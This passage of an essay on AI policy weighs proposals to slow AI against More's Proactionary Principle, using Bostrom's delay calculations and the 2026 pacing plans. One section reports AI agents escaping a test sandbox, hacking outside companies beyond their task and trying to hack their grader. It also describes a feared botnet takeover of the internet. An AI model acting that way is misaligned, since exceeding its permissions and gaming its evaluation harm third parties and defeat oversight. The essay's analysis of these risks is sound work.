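According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky told the others that they differed in their factual predictions, not in their values. More's earlier writing supports the claim about predictions. In 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he called the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" and expected a surge that might slow down, or perhaps "a series of surges". He returned to the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. He expects economic, social, organizational and psychological obstacles to slow the transition and doubts that human-level AI would automatically lead to superintelligence.

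Much of the disagreement about policy could follow from this. If AI advances in surges with time to recover between them, people can learn from each one and improve their safeguards before the next. If an AI can go from manageable to unstoppable within months, they may never have time to do this. Gradual progress toward superintelligence could still end badly if each step made people more dependent on systems they didn't understand.

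Stellar Moments also reports that More thought language models were reaching their limits and had done nothing truly novel. That claim was soon outdated, as AI models solved open problems in mathematics during 2026. His broader prediction doesn't depend on it, since social and economic obstacles could slow the effects of even a very capable AI.

Supposing that the two sides agree on the odds makes it easier to see whether they also differ in values. If More believed that superintelligence was 95% likely to kill everyone, he would have little reason to want it soon, since the people it killed could not benefit from a cure for ageing. He might still hesitate to support a halt, since in 2000 he wrote that better odds of survival would not by themselves make relinquishment the most ethical choice.

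If the risk is 10%, the case for a halt depends heavily on values. Scher and colleagues call that risk unacceptable, but no forecast could prove this, because it is a judgment about how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. More gives a lot of weight to people who will die of ageing during a delay, and to the freedom that a halt would restrict. Yudkowsky may be right that his quarrel with More is mostly about predictions, because he expects near-certain death. But More could accept MIRI's 10% and still reject the halt without making a factual mistake.

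## How many lives delay costs: Bostrom's calculations of 2003 and 2026

More's principle requires officials to count what people lose through a restriction, and the largest loss anyone attributes to restraining AI is the lives it might have saved. In the January 2026 debate, More argued that advanced AI could save people now alive from dying of ageing, so many of them would die as a result of a halt.

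Whether the deaths during a delay outweigh the gain in safety depends on how many people die, how much safer AI becomes in the meantime, and whose lives count. Bostrom has done the calculation twice, counting different people each time, and got nearly opposite results.

### Everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay prevents a vast number of worthwhile lives. Even so, he concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximize the probability that humanity eventually settles space rather than go as fast as possible.

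Suppose that people could live in space for a billion years, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving long enough to get there. A delay of *T* years that raises this chance to 81% breaks even when

0.81 × (1 − *T* ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.80,

which makes *T* about 12 million years. Bostrom's own estimate was that one percentage point of existential risk is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a thirty-year halt on AI would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of survival by a few millionths of a percentage point.

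The result depends on giving people who may never exist the same weight as people who do. The roughly 60 million deaths each year barely affect it.

On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case those now alive. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the loss of future generations would not make it worse. A century's delay would be almost useless to people now alive, since nearly all of them would die before it ended.

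### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what the person-affecting view implies. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease who will soon die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom makes the point that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

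His simplest model offers a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

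(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where he commented that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The model compares only averages, which can hide large differences in who benefits. If the new medicine reached only one person in ten, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit on acceptable risk would still be 77%, even though the other nine would be risking their lives for no benefit.

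### How long to wait

The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. A life expectancy of 40 years makes *m*₀ equal to 1/40, or 2.5%, and 1,400 years makes *m*₁ about 0.07%. Safety research reduces the risk from a launch by a fixed share each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

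*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Before that point, another month of research saves more people than die of ordinary causes in that month; after it, research saves fewer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p* is 18.6%. The risk falls to that level after about eight months. The table gives Bostrom's best delays for several cases.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
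|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense in this model only if the danger is large and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If progress is very fast, a long delay is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, the danger falls too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

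### A simple break-even

A rougher calculation needs only the current death rate and the current risk. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the people alive. Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. Someone alive today would have an 80% chance of surviving the launch. After a year's delay, the same person has to survive both the year and the launch. If the risk from the launch is then *p*, waiting is better when

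0.9925 × (1 − *p*) > 0.80,

or when *p* is below about 19.4%. So a year's delay helps people now alive only if it removes at least 0.6 percentage points of risk, or about 3% of the danger. An immediate launch would have killed a fifth of the 62 million anyway, so waiting costs about 50 million lives, and a reduction of 0.6 percentage points saves about the same number.

Waiting is harder to justify when the risk is small. If the risk starts at 5%, a year of research has to remove about a seventh of it to make up for the year's deaths. If it starts at 0.5%, even removing all of it would not be enough.

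The answer also varies with age. If the risk from AI is 20% now, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying within the year gains from waiting a year only if the risk falls below 15% in that time, whereas a healthy 20-year-old gains if it falls to 19.9%.

At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the risk would have to fall to 17.9% within the year, a reduction of a tenth instead of 3%. He chose that rate because it produces the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people die late in life. His model therefore overstates the number of lives lost to a short delay.

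The death rate of people now alive will rise as they grow older, but even at 1% a year, the best delay in the example above is 8.6 years rather than eight months. Bostrom reasonably asks readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but this correction lengthens the best delay more than tenfold.

### Whose deaths count

For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the formula leaves out individual deaths, and the only reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined this kind of trade-off. The table compares the two approaches when the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The 0.2% in the last row is invented.

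| What people risk by waiting | Yearly rate | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Their own deaths, at a more realistic rate | 1% | 8.6 years | 8.1% |
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.2% | 22.5 years | 1.9% |

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". Even people who count all future generations might therefore launch AI before it was completely safe.

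Binder also noticed that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques could sometimes backfire. Suppose an elderly company owner would launch at a 20% risk but not at 40%. A technique that cuts the risk from 40% to 20% could then persuade the owner to launch when waiting would have been better for everyone else.

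### Better lives and impatience

The break-even calculation leaves out the quality of life after a launch and the possibility that people care less about the distant future. Bostrom's later models include both. He also allows for diminishing returns, so an extra decade is worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would live for 1,390. The table shows how the best delay changes when the risk falls by a tenth each year. All the models use his high death rate.

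| Model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years lose 3% of their value each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, but life after a launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future usually favours waiting, because most of the benefit from a launch would come centuries later. But if life after a launch would be far better, discounting becomes a reason to hurry. None of these changes makes the best policy very cautious. In the last model, if the risk starts at 50%, people should still launch once it falls to about 21%.

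Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off should therefore accept a shorter delay. The argument holds only if those people would receive the benefits. Poor people often get new medicines late, and someone who expected to wait decades for rejuvenation would have less reason to accept the risk of an early launch.

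### Pausing before the launch

In the models so far, safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go faster once developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because researchers could then study that system and use it in their work. He calls the time before developers have such a system Phase 1, and any pause between having it and launching it Phase 2.

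In one of his scenarios, such a system already exists. Researchers first reduce the risk by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for another year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to about 10.5% after the first 1.3 years, but five more years reduce it only to about 8%. Bostrom therefore calculates that the best pause is 1.3 years. It would be about four months if the risk started at 5%, and 6.3 years if it started at 80%.

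If Phase 1 would normally take five years but could be shortened, the best policy in the model is to rush through it and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is nearly the reverse of the treaty that MIRI staff drafted, which would stop developers before they had such a system.

The model's result depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes but does not demonstrate. Yudkowsky would expect far less progress, since he thinks engineers can't see what goals such systems have. The model also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch. If there were a 5% chance that the system would escape during testing, the total risk of pausing would be about 15% instead of 10.5%. That is still lower than 20%, but it weakens the case for rushing to build the dangerous system.

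Another version makes the length of the pause depend on safety tests. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. People launch early if the system keeps passing, and otherwise they wait. In the scenario where the system already exists, the average wait is 1.7 years if the true initial risk was 5%, and 7.3 years if it was 80%. This is a good use of More's timely review, because people learn something before the irreversible step. But one passed test is weak evidence of safety, since a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

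A pause also needs someone to carry it out. Bostrom would most like a leading developer to use up its lead over competitors on extra precautions, because the pause then ends by itself and needs no new authority. However, he puts the current lead at "a small number of months", less than the 1.3 years his example requires. A longer pause would need help from competitors or governments, and he warns that a government ban could drive research underground, move it into the military or become permanent. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking their biggest data centres.

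### Replies to Bostrom

In February 2026, the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the paper's abstract in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, worried that people would repeat the surgery comparison and the nautical slogan without the assumptions behind them. The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance, but many readers would not realize how much the paper's conclusions depend on it.

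Kulveit mainly objected that Bostrom left out much of what people now alive want. They may want their children to have happy lives, the world to continue after them, or the world to remain one they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a longer delay and concern for elderly parents a shorter one. That answers only part of the objection, because someone with no children or living parents may still hope that humanity survives.

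The LessWrong user habryka went further and called the stance "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case nobody might be alive today. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He was right, and even a small concern for the future changes the result considerably.

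One commenter tested this by rerunning Bostrom's model, and found a wrong entry in one of his tables. If people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations, the best delay in the standard example would rise from eight months to 11 years. Average life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the best delay would be at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered.

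Bostrom told his critics that the person-affecting stance was not the one he would endorse "all-things-considered". He thought it might be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and so worth examining separately. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that the paper's delays are not his recommendations. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

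Other commenters accepted the focus on people now alive but thought the model omitted bad outcomes. The user cousin_it argued that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for instance if it obeyed a few powerful people who used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life was as bad as the hoped-for one was good, each percentage point of servitude risk should count twice as much as a point of extinction risk. Max More might share this fear, given his objection to a global authoritarian regime.

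The comparison with surgery also obscures the question of consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who refused. Bostrom answered that one can analyse the options without deciding who should choose between them. That is true of his calculations, but they can't show that a company may impose even a favourable gamble on people who reject it.

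Supporters of a halt can also distinguish killing people from failing to save them. On this view, a company whose AI kills people is responsible for their deaths, whereas a government that delays a cure lets people die of disease. More's principle gives little weight to this distinction, because it counts the losses from a restriction in full. A government that forbids a treatment also does more than fail to provide it. But the distinction could still matter to someone who thinks killing a person is worse than letting one die.

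### Research on ageing

In February 2026 David Wood proposed funding research on ageing to reduce the pressure to hurry with AI. This is a version of differential technological development, since better treatments for ageing would mean fewer people die while waiting for safer AI. It also responds to More's argument, because superintelligence would no longer be the only hope for people who want to live much longer.

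By Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, halving the 2.5% death rate he assumes would lengthen the best delay from eight months to 6.6 years. Cutting the death rate by nine-tenths would lengthen the delay to nearly 24 years. The effect is smaller in his two-phase model, where most of the safety progress comes early and people discount the future. If the death rate in that model fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20% but rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50%.

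People might decide to wait even before the treatment arrived. Bostrom suggests that if they became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would expect to outlive the delay. In the LessWrong discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best delay.

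That progress would be difficult to achieve. Bostrom noted that it has been slow so far, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change the world's death rate. One commenter complained that he never estimated how likely a breakthrough was without superintelligence, even though that likelihood could greatly change his answer. Bostrom suggested that AI might speed up the research before anyone built a superintelligence, and gave this as another reason to pause late. But specialized AI could also help with medicine during an earlier halt, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow developers to keep building it.

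More and Yudkowsky could both support Wood's proposal. It restricts nobody, and even partial success would be worth having whatever happened with AI. It would do least for the very old, because a treatment that took twenty years to develop would come too late for most of them. They also have the strongest personal reason to want superintelligence soon.

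## Whether the restraint proposals of 2026 pass the principle's own tests

Three proposals for slowing AI appeared between July and November 2026, and each is the kind of specific restriction More wrote his principle to judge. None goes as far as the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. All three come from people who expect AI to bring great benefits, so they can hardly object when More asks them to count what would be lost by delaying it.

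### Three proposals for slowing down

The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, wants the longest delay. In July it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the US and Chinese governments intervene. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast, and its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

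Axios' *First look* reports that the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", and that companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence instead of racing in secret. Outsiders could inspect everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the deal would also ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, and that the whole process is meant to stay reversible.

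Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later the same month. Its only request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,386, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

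Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed the letter. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible US law with five main rules:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
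3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to January, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

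Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to the subject through transhumanism, but Amodei says he started as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medicine. Kokotajlo came from an AI company, and the letter's 1,386 signatories have little in common beyond their industry. Even so, Amodei's hopes are close to More's. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows from experience the harm from delay that More warns about.

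### Who would have to prove what

The table applies five requirements from the 2008 version of *The Proactionary Principle* to the three proposals.

| Requirement | Plan A | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on those who restrict (part 1) | Developers would bear it | Hardly arises | Mixed |
| Lost benefits (part 3) | Large | Almost none so far | A few months' worth |
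| Significant probability and severity (part 7) | Only if the risk of extinction or a similar disaster is significant | Not needed yet | Probably met for cyberattacks |
| As narrow as possible but still effective (part 7) | Broad, but gains ten years | Narrow | Narrow, but may gain too little time |
| Timely review (part 10) | Reversible by design | Nothing to review yet | Officials could lengthen the wait |

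The letter does best, mainly because it restricts nothing. If the US government spent $1 billion on methods for checking what happens inside data centres and never used them, it would lose about $1 billion. Sunstein recommended buying this kind of option against irreversible harm. Max More could object that governments tend to use the powers they acquire. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

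Amodei's rules divide the burden of proof in a way that he may not have intended. The second rule lets officials, following a defined procedure, block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". The natural reading is that officials must show the risk. Under the fifth rule, a company whose model has become much more capable would presumably have to show that its safety measures have kept up. If tests of a new model were inconclusive, the company would win under the second rule but lose under the fifth. Since both rules would apply, the government could stop the model.

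Plan A is much further from More's position. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants to prevent the most dangerous systems "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". This is the Wingspread rule applied to a single technology. It could be consistent with part 1 if advocates of the delay had first made their case against superintelligence in general. A state that bans private nuclear weapons, similarly, doesn't have to argue against each owner separately. Whether the advocates have made that case depends on the evidence about probability.

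### Whether the probability is significant

In February 2026 the organizers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25%, the mean 34%, and the lowest 5%. An official who accepted even the lowest answer would find it hard to call the risk insignificant.

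However, although this group knows more about the risk than most people, anyone who considered it negligible probably chose a different career. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, which could leave everyone alive, and one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

Of the 59 experts, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, a separate risk from AI acting on its own. Max More, who fears that a worldwide halt would require an authoritarian regime, could cite that concern too.

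An earlier forecasting tournament, which included experts and people with good forecasting records, produced a much wider spread. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. With a range that wide, the choice of policy depends almost entirely on which forecaster one relies on.

How AI systems behaved in 2026 is better evidence in some respects. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

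Nobody was hurt, and the attacks did little economic damage. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to blame only one company, because similar but less severe incidents have happened at others, including Anthropic.

These incidents show that an AI can do harm that nobody asked for. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could kill everyone. Suppose someone thought there was a 20% chance that advanced AI would turn against people, and that incidents like these were three times as likely if it will as if it won't. The incidents should raise that estimate to about 43%. If such an AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, the overall risk would rise from 2% to 4.3%. If it had only a 0.1% chance, the risk would rise from 0.02% to 0.043%. The incidents roughly double the overall risk in both cases, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of 100.

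Amodei tries to close part of the gap with a forecast. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would not be an existential catastrophe, because most of humanity would survive and could learn from it.

A 10% annual chance of $300 billion in damage is an expected loss of $30 billion a year, and testing a handful of companies' models should cost far less. The evidence is therefore probably good enough to justify requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, even for an official who gives no weight to extinction. Only a danger on the scale of extinction, or of a permanent loss of control, could justify a ten-year delay.

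Amodei also objects to treating the probability as fixed, like a roll of the dice. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices could make it "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, Part 7 has no single answer, because the risk might be significant from a careless company but not from a careful one. That favours rules that distinguish between companies, such as testing requirements, over rules that stop all of them.

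### How much time the rules would gain

In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now that models are more capable, he thinks "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly argues for pausing late, when there is a powerful system to study.

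But his rules would delay superintelligence by less than a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delay is still longer than the wait itself, presumably because each model arrives a little later, which also delays its use in developing the next one.

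Lifland used the same group's modelling and found similar effects. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days at the median, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it can keep improving its methods during the postponement.

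All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so they could be badly wrong. They also measure only time. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the postponement let Anthropic move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That work could be worth more than three days.

More's narrowness test requires a restriction to be effective as well as narrow. The waiting period is easily narrow enough, since customers could use the new model at once, and under Anthropic's version so could safety researchers. Whether it is effective depends on its purpose. A 60-day wait may give evaluators enough time to catch a dangerous model before it helps to build its successor, but it is much too short to gain a year for alignment research. If the resulting delay stayed at roughly twice the wait, gaining a year would require a wait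 of about six months.

Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small will take many years. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the two governments negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. This plan could be effective in a way that Amodei's is not, but it needs an agreement that may never come. Under Part 6, officials should prefer proposals "more likely to be accomplished with the available resources", which favours Amodei's plan. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending the right policy, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

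### What the delays would cost

Plan A would still allow rapid economic growth. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which AI has taken over so much work by the mid-2030s that just 8% of Americans have paid jobs, with "economic growth roughly doubling every year". "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Many of the benefits of AI would therefore arrive before superintelligence. But any cure that only a superintelligence could find would be delayed by up to ten years, and part 3 requires an estimate of that loss.

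The table gives a rough calculation based on the figure of 170,000 deaths a day from Bostrom's paper, a population of eight billion, and an assumed 20% risk that launching a superintelligence now would kill everyone. It compares what happens if safety research reduces that risk by 10% or by 1% each year, both of which are invented rates.

| Measure | Delay | Deaths during the delay | Average lives saved, risk falls 10% a year | Average lives saved, risk falls 1% a year |
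|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed training | 3 days | 0.5 million | 1.4 million | 0.1 million |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 6 million | 17 million | 1.6 million |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 21 million | 57 million | 5.5 million |
| Plan A | 10 years | 620 million | 1 billion | 150 million |

The death figures are upper limits, since even a friendly superintelligence could not prevent every death from its first day onward. The first two rows also hold only if Anthropic's competitors don't overtake it while it waits.

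If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, every delay in the table saves more people than could die during it, but if research removes only a hundredth, every delay may lead to more deaths than it prevents. So someone who counts only people now alive needs a further reason to reject Plan A as too long while accepting the 60-day wait, such as a belief that safety research will slow down after the first year. The rate of progress in safety matters more than the length of the delay. That rate is very hard to measure, but all three proposals could improve it by giving researchers better access or more time.

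### Whether anyone would revisit the decision

Under Part 10, a restriction should have a trigger that makes officials review it. Amodei's waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could choose "to increase it substantially". An agency with that power should also have to consider shortening the wait or dropping it. Anthropic's postponed training run has a better trigger, because the company has to decide in January whether its progress on safety justifies starting the run.

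Legislators could easily fix this by making the waiting period expire after two years unless they renewed it. Its supporters would then have to make their case again with two more years of evidence, which would satisfy both parts 1 and 10. However, a deadlocked legislature might let a useful rule lapse at the worst time.

The date in Plan A's title marks the end of a story, not a legal deadline. Reversibility, as in Cascio's principle, is a better safeguard than a deadline, and a slowdown is easier to reverse than a superintelligence. If the two governments ended the deal in 2035, companies could start racing again within months, but nobody could count on undoing a superintelligence's launch. More's review would be most useful before each large increase in capability, while stopping was still possible.

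### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approvals, to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). More took almost the same position in 2023, when he recommended liability and warned against a central Department of AI, which the "qualified agency" in Amodei's plan could become.

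Fixed costs do generally burden smaller companies more. If assessments and tests cost $50 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $200 million would spend 25%. But a business that adapts a small model for its own use would pay nothing, because it would not be at the frontier. The rules would mainly burden newcomers trying to reach the frontier, and they already have to spend enormous sums on chips.

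The waiting period would also be a poor way to protect the leading company, which would give up the most by setting its best model aside. Parekh reports Amodei's point that even six weeks is a long delay when the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Sacks's charge therefore fits the testing and assessment rules better than the speed limit.

Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei but does not reach Sacks's conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, his response to the September essay, he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He thought regulation could change what companies find profitable. Putting the rules into law, as Amodei now proposes, would partly meet the objection to self-policing, although Amodei would still have helped to write them. More's part 2 suggests a remedy, which is to have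 "disinterested experts" evaluate the rules as well as the models.

Amodei and Sacks disagree less about liability than their quarrel suggests. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. He just doesn't think liability is enough by itself. But he would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", so victims would have to prove carelessness. Hanson's scheme would not require that proof. Anyone who wants liability to replace regulation needs this stricter standard more than Amodei, who wants both.
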